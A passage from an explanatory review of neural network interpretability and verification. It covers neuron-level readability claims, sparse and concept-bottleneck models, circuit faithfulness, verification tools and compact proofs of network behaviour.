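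Méloux and colleagues consider several replies. One is that uniqueness doesn't matter as long as an explanation lets people predict and control the network. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different things but predict the same results. Another is to prefer the simplest explanation, though many in these experiments were about equally simple. A stricter rule would require an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. This would settle the four-neuron example, since neither researcher could justify ignoring the other pair of neurons.

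The appeal to usefulness is weaker for engineers than for physicists. All the XOR explanations predict the same behavior for the intact network, but they can predict different behavior after someone edits a neuron, and a designer needs to know what the edit will do. Large language models may be less ambiguous than these toy networks, but Méloux and colleagues reply that someone would have to show why.

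Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders and several other tools can give plausible explanations of networks with random, untrained weights. The title refers to a brain scan in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing every explanation against explicit alternatives.

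*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes that sparse autoencoders have their own identifiability problem, because the features they find are only one of many possible ways to divide up a network's activity. Researchers accepted this because they believed that superposition made individual neurons uninterpretable. In October 2026, one of the people who had established that belief said it was wrong.

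### Cammarata's case against superposition

The classic evidence came from *Zoom In* (2020), by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues, who studied the image classifier InceptionV1. They found one neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. They also found a car detector whose signal spread in the next layer across neurons that seemed to detect dogs. They concluded that the network was storing the car signal among unrelated neurons, from which later layers could recover it.

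Cammarata now rejects both readings in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he offers as a working hypothesis. The Chinese press report *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026) describes the new readings. Under these, the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes. Fox faces, flames and the fronts of cars activate it, while balls, wheels and round faces suppress it. The "dog" neurons detect a symmetrical object facing the camera, which may be a dog or a car.

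According to 高, Cammarata blames the original mistake on the tools. Researchers used to study a neuron by having an optimiser generate the image that activated it most. InceptionV1's training photographs contained so many cats and dogs that the generated images were full of whiskers and fur. Cammarata also says that no later neuron recovers the supposedly hidden car in the car circuit, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

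Cammarata's stronger evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1, in which almost none of the last-layer neurons had been easy to interpret. He applied architectural improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn, and kept the model's size and training data the same. In the new version, he reports, 99–100% of last-layer neurons are easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones used broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated things.

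In a harsher test that 高 describes, Cammarata cut one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. All ten neurons were still readable, and one had replaced ten separate curve detectors. This counts against the idea that networks pack unrelated features together whenever they run out of room. But superposition is only supposed to work for features that rarely occur together, and curves occur in almost every photograph, so a layer of curve detectors isn't the best place to look for it.

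### From image models to language models

Language models had looked worse than image models. In 2023, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write short explanations for GPT-2's 307,000 neurons. According to *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, the explanations accounted for more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 of them, or 1.7%. (A polysemantic neuron is one that responds to several seemingly unrelated things.)

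Cammarata gives a very different figure for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Neurons in such models multiply two numbers, so their activations can be strongly positive or strongly negative. He counts each direction, or pole, separately. In a preliminary audit, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and some 2–4% remained unexplained.

Cammarata warns that these numbers depend on what the auditor counts as one job and how many weak activations the auditor includes. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to steam engines and other voyages. He thinks such weaker responses usually arise through what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things during training. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't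 contain "iy".

The idea is plausible, but the danger is that auditors could use it to connect almost any two things by adding enough intermediate steps. Another of his examples, as 高 retells it, is a neuron that responds to both yellow rapeseed flowers and broccoli, through steps that include dogs in flower fields. Watching the neuron branch during training, as Cammarata says he has done, is better evidence than a story made up afterwards.

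His Goodfire colleagues published more systematic measurements on 10 November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many separate blocks of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each pass raised the loss by only 2.9%.

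Tigges and colleagues then traced what drives each neuron and what uses its output. Most neurons had a single role or one that far outweighed the others, though some were genuinely polysemantic. AI agents also wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.
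- A model used it to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting the simulated values into the network recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron.
- A model used it to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The third result is impressive because a vague description would hardly be enough to beat 10 billion tokens of real text. The first result is easier to achieve than it sounds. Suppose a neuron responds to one passage in 1,000, and the judge is wrong about 5% of those passages and 5% of the rest. Among 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995, so about 98% of the passages it flagged would be false positives.

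The sparsity figure came from one model. On 28 November, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reported a test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The test measured what share of each model's neurons had to stay active on each token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. That share fell as models grew, for example from 37.9% to 21.5% in Google's Gemma 3 family. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still rose in all four families of dense models, which have no router.

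| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The Goodfire model's figure also depends on which neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues had left one always-on expert untouched. inneratom-ai calculate that with this expert included, the model was keeping about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the number to 12%. These calculations don't test Cammarata's 90% figure, which is about labels, and inneratom-ai plan a separate study of that.

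### Labels, interactions and behaviour

The critics raised their first objections before the companion paper appeared. *Media Monitor* summarises the ones that MIT Technology Review collected. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the research group ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition and is now at Google DeepMind, found the essay interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) adds that Nanda thinks Cammarata uses the word "readable" too broadly.

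Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be right because they measure different things. Cammarata's number is the share of neuron poles that someone can label. A person can label a neuron without knowing how it interacts with others, and can know the interactions without being able to predict what the network will do. In the hand-written quotation network, the labels "quotation mark" and "double mark" fit the two neurons perfectly, but they don't describe the copying step, and even someone who knew that step would not expect the failure at 55 words.

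The evidence for labels is now fairly good. Besides Goodfire's results, it includes *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which examined both what activates neurons and what they add to a language model's output. The study found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to questions on two seemingly unrelated topics, the Gospels and the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, but adds "John" in both cases.

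Much less is known about how neurons interact. Tigges and colleagues trace interactions one neuron at a time, while the largest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 neurons for a single token. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata concedes that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. Some researchers avoid part of the problem by training sparse circuits, in which each neuron has few connections.

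The evidence is weakest for predicting behaviour. The 73% figure is for one simulated neuron in its strong range, and errors could build up if someone replaced thousands of neurons with their descriptions. Even tiny networks can be hard to explain well enough to predict, which is why Hilton's group published AlgZoo, a collection of such networks, as a challenge.

The choice of test texts matters as well. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests testing neuron descriptions on gibberish, on prompts meant to break a model's safety training, and on invented patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. It proposes judging an explanation by whether it predicts the model's behaviour better than simply reading the prompt would. Wang and colleagues' account of GPT-2 met a version of this standard when it predicted that a second "Mary" would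 cause mistakes.

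## Training networks to be readable

Researchers who analyze an ordinary network have to work with whatever connections training left in it. They can also change the training so that the finished network has fewer connections to trace. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by forcing nearly all of a transformer's weights to be exactly 0.

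### Keeping one weight in a thousand

The training method adds one step to the usual loop. After each optimiser update, it keeps the largest weights in every matrix, ignoring signs, and sets the rest to 0. For example, if half the weights are kept, a matrix holding 0.9, −0.1, 0.3 and −1.2 becomes 0.9, 0, 0 and −1.2. A weight set to 0 still receives updates, and it is kept again if an update makes it larger than one of the kept weights. The share of weights kept starts high and falls over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is left.

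In a dense model, where connections aren't limited, a neuron can read every number in the residual stream, so training can spread one piece of information over hundreds of them. A neuron with only a handful of connections can't read that many, which pushes training to store each piece in a few numbers.

Gao and colleagues trained their models on Python code and wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a program. One task is to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, they pruned the model with an optimiser that searched for the smallest circuit that still reached a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. They froze each pruned part at its average activation over the pretraining text, a method called mean ablation.

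The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same pretraining loss. Performance fell sharply when the researchers ablated only the circuit. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes (neurons and other single values) and 9 edges (nonzero weights between them). The hand-written quotation network copies its layout. However, the researchers read only three circuits by hand, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

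### Counting brackets

A flat Python list such as [1, 2, 3] ends with one bracket, and a nested list such as [[1, 2], [3, 4]] ends with two. Gao and colleagues found that one of their models chooses between the two endings in three steps:

1. Each opening bracket produces a signal at its own token.
2. An attention head gives all the tokens so far about the same share, so it computes the average of that signal.
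3. A second head compares the average with a threshold. If the average is higher, the model closes the list with two brackets.

But the average shrinks as the text grows. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Ten tokens into a flat list with one opening bracket, the average is 0.1. Ten tokens into a nested list with two opening brackets, it is 0.2, so the model gets both right. After 20 tokens, however, the nested list's average falls to 0.1, and the model closes it with a single bracket. The quotation network fails at the 55th word for much the same reason.

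The unpruned model does fail on long nested lists, and its errors follow the size of the averaged signal. The circuit also implies that stray opening brackets earlier in the text should raise the average. When the researchers put some in a code comment, the same model closed a flat list with two brackets.

This successful prediction is much better evidence than a plausible label. Gao and colleagues call the averaged signal "nesting depth", which fits the examples in the task. But the label would also fit a model that added 1 at each opening bracket and subtracted 1 at each closing bracket, and that model would handle long lists correctly. The prediction distinguishes between the two mechanisms, and it would have failed if the researchers had misread the circuit.

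Dense models of similar ability also fail on long lists. They may be averaging too, but the researchers didn't trace their circuits. Even in the sparse model, the explanation covers only one task. The circuit's six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts the researchers left out as redundant have another 1,217. The researchers think this circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task.

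### Circuits that pruning can invent

Testing the whole model matters because pruning can produce a circuit that the model doesn't use. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, and on the third the difference was smaller and less consistent.

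Drori then pruned a model for a nonsense task in which the next word had to be "is" after a phrase about a man and "when" after a phrase about a woman. The pruning left a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. Ordinary stories don't continue with "is" and "when" in this pattern, so the pruning had probably created the behaviour by deleting some nodes and keeping others.

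In another test, a pronoun had to match the first of two people in a sentence. During pruning, the two were always a man and a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person. The whole model didn't rely on this shortcut, since it gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% even when both people were the same sex. Many of the pruned circuits used it and got nearly all of the same-sex sentences wrong.

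Drori set deleted parts to 0, which gave smaller but perhaps less faithful circuits than mean ablation. The results therefore don't directly refute OpenAI's circuits, and Drori stresses that they count against the pruning method rather than sparse training. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass stricter tests of faithfulness.

### One weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided pruning by studying single weights across ordinary text. They set a weight to 0, found where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 short rules describing those places. For one weight in OpenAI's model, the best rule was that the current word is "import" or "from".

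To pass, a rule must apply to no more than half of the text. Restoring the weight only where the rule applies must recover at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else must recover at most 25%. For comparison, the researchers ran the same test on two dense models, one with the same architecture as Drori's sparse model and the other Pythia-70m, a small general-purpose model.

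| Model | Passed on the text used to write the rule | Passed on one new sample | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Its dense twin | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

*Share of nonzero weights with a passing rule.*

Without a check on new text, such a test can easily make a dense model look more readable than it is. One in eight weights in Pythia-70m would seem readable, but almost none of their rules hold on new text. The sparse models still do clearly better on the strictest test, though most of their weights fail it. Some of these weights may have roles that a short rule about nearby words can't express. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

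### What readability costs

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Much of the difference arises because AI chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers and can't easily skip zeros scattered through a block. Better software could reduce the difference, but the team thinks such models are unlikely ever to match the efficiency of dense ones.

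Readability also trades off against ability. In a model of fixed size, allowing fewer nonzero weights shrinks the circuits but raises the loss. Making the model bigger while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improves both. But the researchers had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, still lists this as a challenge. Even GPT-2 small, from 2019, has about 85 million weights in its layers.

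Limiting how many neurons are active seems to involve a smaller trade-off. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories and let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer respond to any given token. Given descriptions of these neurons, a language model identified which passages activated them with 86.6% accuracy, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. They estimate that cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 requires only about 2.3 times as many neurons in total to keep the loss the same.

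However, readable neurons can still have thousands of connections. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, reports that neurons in ordinary language models already give as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do. If this is right, the main benefit of sparse weights is simpler connections. Leo Gao similarly argues in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that sparse weights are a straightforward way to guarantee sparse interactions but come "at a terrible cost" in training.

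### Applying sparsity to existing models

Engineers would also like to understand the dense models they already use. Gao and colleagues tried to do this with "bridges", which translate activations between a dense model and a sparse one trained alongside it. They took the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, changed it from double to single, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A second attempt, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both were hand-picked cases in a four-layer model, so they show only that the method can work.

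Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from the dense model's own weights. They replace a weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ AB

Factoring a weight matrix into two sparse matrices, A and B, inserts a row of new units between the matrix's inputs and its outputs. A connects each unit to a few inputs, and B connects it to a few outputs. Researchers can then ablate the units one at a time, as they would neurons.

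Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and neuron-layer matrices in GPT-2 small with sparse decompositions, which gave a loss of 3.90. Adjusting the remaining nonzero values lowered the loss to 3.44, almost the same as the 3.45 of a model trained to be sparse from the start with equally many nonzero weights. The method used 20.6 million tokens, not counting GPT-2's original training, compared with 2.9 billion for the model trained to be sparse. On the task of choosing between "Mary" and "John", ablating the circuit they found in the decomposed GPT-2 harmed performance, whereas ablating the circuit in the model trained to be sparse made little difference or helped.

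This is a large reduction, but the adjustment trained the new version to predict text, not to imitate GPT-2, so it may have changed some mechanisms. The comparison also measures circuits by their number of connections, and a small circuit isn't necessarily understandable. Yan and colleagues found that units can interact, and warn against assuming that each one is independent or has a single meaning. They have tried the method on a much larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, but replaced only one matrix.

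### A layer of named concepts

Another approach makes only the network's last step readable. A concept-bottleneck model first computes how strongly each concept on a list, such as "legal" or "apology", applies to the input, then works out its answer from those values. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a strict bottleneck may discard useful information that the list doesn't cover. Some designs therefore add an unlabeled channel for that information.

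The company Guide Labs used such a design in Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe a layer that splits the transformer's final activations, h, into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is the combined contribution of the named concepts, u is the combined contribution of concepts the model found without labels, and ε is the remainder. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* reports about 33,000 named concepts and 100,000 unnamed ones. The model scores each possible next word with a weighted sum of these activations, so every score also splits exactly into three parts.

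Information that no concept captures can still reach the output, even though Guide Labs writes in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* that "every prediction must go through concepts". This is because ε is defined as h − k − u, so adding k, u and ε gives h again. Madsen and colleagues discouraged the model from relying on ε by randomly dropping it during training. They also tried a version without ε, but it lost so much ability that they put ε back. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* reports that removing ε from the trained model has only a small effect on several benchmarks, which suggests that those tasks don't depend on it much.

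By the measure in the August paper, named and unnamed concepts together account for 87.6% of the word scores on average. If the named concepts contribute 2 to a word's score, the unnamed ones 5 and the remainder 1, the concepts' share is 7/8, or 87.5%. The share would be the same if the named concepts contributed 6 and the unnamed ones 1. A high share therefore doesn't show that most of the information passes through named concepts.

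Named concepts can also carry information unrelated to their names, a problem known as concept leakage. For example, small differences in the strength of "legal" could encode something other than law. To limit this, Madsen and colleagues often replaced the model's concept values with the correct labels early in training, then phased the replacements out. Late in the main training run, the named and unnamed parts began to overlap. Further training with a revised penalty reduced the overlap by 19%, although the overlap measure detects only linear relationships.

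Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six older open models of similar size scored between 48.2% and 67.3%. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the concept layer. Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the layer, over a roughly thousandfold range of computing budgets. They report that the layer makes performance slightly worse and that this effect does not grow with scale.

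Adding a concept layer takes far less compute than making the weights sparse, but it explains much less of the model. The layer holds about 4% of Steerling-8B's weights, and nearly all the rest belong to an ordinary transformer. If the model applies the concept "legal" to a sentence, an engineer can calculate how this affects the next word, but the layer doesn't show how the transformer identified the sentence as legal.

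## Proving properties of a network

Sparse weights and named concepts make a network easier to read, but researchers still have to check their readings on sample texts. A proof also covers inputs nobody has tried. To get one, an engineer has to specify a network, a set of allowed inputs and a set of forbidden outputs. A program called a verifier then searches for either a proof that no allowed input produces a forbidden output or a counterexample, which is an allowed input that does. Sometimes the verifier runs out of time before it finds either.

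### Bounds and branches

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Suppose any output above 1.5 is forbidden. The simplest method, interval bounds, computes the lowest and highest values each part can take. Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, and y is at most 2. This bound is correct, but it doesn't rule out an output of 1.6.

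Splitting the inputs into two cases solves the problem. If x₁ is at least x₂, the second unit is 0 and y = x₁ − x₂. If x₁ is smaller, the first unit is 0 and y = x₂ − x₁. Both differences are at most 1, so the true bound is 1 and the network is safe.

This answer follows immediately from the fact that the two units are never on together. In a network that sums 50 such pairs, each with its own two inputs, the same fact gives a bound of 50 in one line, without checking 2⁵⁰ combinations of cases.

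Modern verifiers start with sharper bounds than intervals. If the input z of a ReLU lies between −1 and 1, the output is never above the straight line (z + 1)/2. For the two-unit network this gives

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel, so the verifier does not need to split. This method is called linear bound propagation because the verifier passes linear formulas, not numbers, from layer to layer.

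Linear bounds aren't always tight enough. For example, let y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), with x between −1 and 1. The highest output is 0.5, at x = 0.5. To bound y from above, a verifier needs a line above the first unit, such as (x + 1)/2, and a line below the second, which can be α(2x − 1) for any α between 0 and 1. With α = 0, the bound on y is 1. With α = ¼, the x terms cancel and the bound falls to 0.75, but no choice of α does better. To get a tighter bound, the verifier has to split the input range at 0. For negative x, both units output 0, so y is 0. For x ≥ 0, the first unit equals x, and α = ½ gives a bound of exactly 0.5.

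*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines these steps. The verifier adjusts the slopes by gradient steps (the α part) and builds the conditions of each split into the bounds (the β part). It splits using a method called branch-and-bound, in which it computes a bound for each branch, drops the branches that the bound shows to be safe, and splits the others again. A network with 300 ReLUs could have 2³⁰⁰ branches, so the method depends on dropping most of them early.

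### How much verifiers can prove

VNN-COMP is an annual contest for neural network verification tools, which the organisers run on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. The main track of the 2026 contest had 24 benchmarks, with 467 networks and 3,373 problems. The networks ranged from about 100 weights to 138 million. α,β-CROWN won by solving 3,164 problems (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding counterexamples in 1,182. It had also won in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

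| Networks | Weights | Proofs | Counterexamples | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| safeNLP (sentence classifiers) | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 1,080 |
| CIFAR-100 (image classifiers) | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 200 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 45 |
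| VGG-16 (photo classifier) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 18 |

*Results for α,β-CROWN on six of the 24 benchmarks.*

The 94% depends on the choice of problems. The tiny safeNLP networks supply almost a third of the problems, and without them the figure is 91%. Several of the image benchmarks, however, lower the figure because their proposers had removed the easiest cases.

When researchers first tried to verify the ACAS Xu networks, some properties took days and some runs never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem. Much of the best tools' success comes from branching. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that uses linear bounds and doesn't branch, found 544 proofs, while the winner found 1,982.

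The number of weights in a network doesn't reliably predict how hard it is to prove the network's properties. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, though some of them allowed only one pixel to change. It proved only 123 of 200 properties of vision transformers with less than a thousandth as many weights, even though their designers had made them shallow and replaced a normalisation step to make verification easier. This matters for language models, which are far larger transformers.

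Many of the properties are about local robustness, where the verifier has to prove that no slight change to the colour values in an image changes the classifier's answer. Networks usually need special training to make this provable, which lowers their accuracy. One network trained for changes of up to 2 steps on the 255-step colour scale classifies 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify 66.0%. For a network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8 steps, the figures are 57.2% and 35.5%.

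Other specifications are closer to what an engineer would ask for. Some limit the error of a network that looks up records in a database, some require a larger input to give a larger output, and some limit how far a network's plan for a power grid may violate the grid's physical constraints. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that predict when aircraft parts will wear out, because aviation authorities demand rigorous methods before they approve such products.

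### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round. In ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, evaluating 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 from left to right gives 0, because the computer can't store 100,000,001. Subtracting first gives 1. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic can therefore fail for the running network when an output is close to the forbidden set. Verifiers can allow for rounding, and PyRAT's developers say their verifier does so on ordinary processors.

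Rounding also complicated the contest's rules. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that slightly missed the stated limits. One tool could then prove the original property while another refuted a slightly looser version, and both answers would count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required inputs to meet the specification exactly and computed the outputs themselves with one fixed version of the software. If an output missed the forbidden set by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the counterexample no longer overruled another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this only makes borderline results repeatable, since another machine might still give a different answer.

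Verifiers also have bugs. The organisers recorded 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer properties, far more than the winner. But almost none of those properties had a known counterexample, so a wrong answer of "safe" would probably not have been penalised. ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other benchmarks. The organisers hope to eventually require every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

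### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

All of these tools can be used without understanding the network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether understanding a network makes proofs about it shorter. They trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each has one attention head and no ordinary neurons. Their average accuracy is 99.92%.

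The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, and it copies whatever it attends to. Given 3, 7, 8 and 5, the head gives the 8 about 76% of its attention, so the network outputs 8.

Gross and colleagues wanted to prove a minimum accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences. They wrote 102 proof strategies that use different amounts of this explanation. Most of each proof is a record of a computation, so they measured each proof's length by counting arithmetic operations.

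| Strategy | Operations | Accuracy it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also avoid checking every set of three numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with shared terms bounded separately | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

*Averages over the 151 transformers.*

The second strategy works because an attention head outputs a mixture. For a given largest number and last number, if the network is right when the remaining places hold only 3s, and also when they hold only 5s, it must be right when they hold some of each. The strategy cuts the work by a factor of about 4 million and lowers the proven accuracy by less than 5 percentage points.

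The third strategy relies more heavily on the explanation, using the fact that attention to a number depends almost entirely on its size and hardly at all on the query number. The last row shows how loose the bound becomes if the proof takes the worst case of two terms separately when both depend on the same number. The interval bound of 2 in the two-unit example was too loose for the same reason.

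A proof has to assume that every part the explanation leaves out takes its worst possible value. Gross and colleagues compare this to ablation, which uses zeros or averages instead. The explanation therefore has to be accurate as well as short. Proofs of a given length tended to give better bounds for the transformers whose attention came closest to depending on size alone.

The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call structureless error. After they subtract the pattern they understand from each weight matrix, small errors remain that look like noise. These mostly cancel in the network, but they can't assume this in a proof. A hundred independent errors of 0.01, each as likely to be positive as negative, typically add up to about 0.1, but in the worst case they add up to 1. When they simplified three of the matrices separately, the bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude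 larger than the actual error, and the proof guaranteed nothing useful.

This happened in a one-layer network, and errors have more chances to build up in a deep one. There may be no short explanation of why the errors cancel, in which case better interpretability wouldn't help. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for estimates of typical error, which would mean giving up the guarantee.

Compact proofs are also useful for judging explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) states that a good explanation should improve the trade-off between a tight bound and a short proof. A vague label can't do that because it contains nothing a proof can use.

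### Adding neurons, and choosing between explanations

The transformers that pick the largest number have no MLP layer. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies the MLP layer in networks that add numbers with the Pizza algorithm. Earlier work had found that this layer doubles an angle, but only by running the layer on every input.

Yip and colleagues noticed that each neuron responds most strongly at its own angle φ, and that these angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Each neuron's output weights follow a wave shifted by twice its φ. Adding up the neurons is then like adding up thin rectangles to find the area under a curve, and the exact area is

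∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

where φ runs once around the circle, a and b are the numbers to add, c is a possible answer and k sets the frequency. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum. Mathematicians know how to bound the error of such a sum of rectangles, so the researchers could bound the layer's error from its weights without trying all 3,481 pairs of inputs. Their bounds are informative in the sense that the error is smaller than the signal, which is a low bar. The analysis also explained how the networks cope with pairs that the Pizza method handles badly: they use extra waves at twice each main frequency.

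Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used compact proofs to compare rival explanations. They studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Two earlier papers had explained such networks in different ways, and Wu and colleagues found structure that both had missed. To turn their explanation into a proof, they built an idealised network from it and calculated how much higher the right answer scores than the runner-up. They then bounded how much the real network's scores can differfrom the ideal one's. Wherever the margin is larger than the possible difference, the real network must be right. This guarantee is valid even if the explanation is false, though it will then be weak.

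For 45% of the networks, this method proved an accuracy of at least 95% about three times faster than trying all the inputs, which is a modest speed-up. It gave a weaker result for the rest. The researchers could not get a useful bound from either earlier explanation alone. Even with its limits, the method is a better way to choose between explanations than asking which sounds more plausible.

One part of these networks contains the pair of units from the start of this section. Each rearrangement is either even or odd, depending on how many swaps it takes, and the network represents this as p = 1 or p = −1. For two rearrangements it computes

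1 − ReLU(p₁ − p₂) − ReLU(p₂ − p₁)

This is 1 if the two rearrangements are both even or both odd, and −1 if they differ. The combined rearrangement is even in the first case and odd in the second.

### Circuits with a certificate

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used α,β-CROWN to certify circuits over continuous ranges of inputs instead of testing them only on samples. They define two guarantees:

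- A circuit has input robustness if, for every input within a stated distance of the chosen examples, its output stays within a tolerance δ of the full network's output. The removed parts are held at fixed values.
- A circuit has patching robustness if its output on the examples stays within δ whatever values the removed parts take, as long as the full network could produce those values on some input in a stated range.

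To check input robustness, the researchers connect the full network and a copy of the circuit to the same inputs, forming one larger network. The verifier must then prove that the two outputs never differ by more than δ. The researchers compare circuits certified this way with circuits found by testing samples.

| Networks | Size, sampled | Size, certified | Sampled circuits that were robust | Time per certified circuit |
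|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

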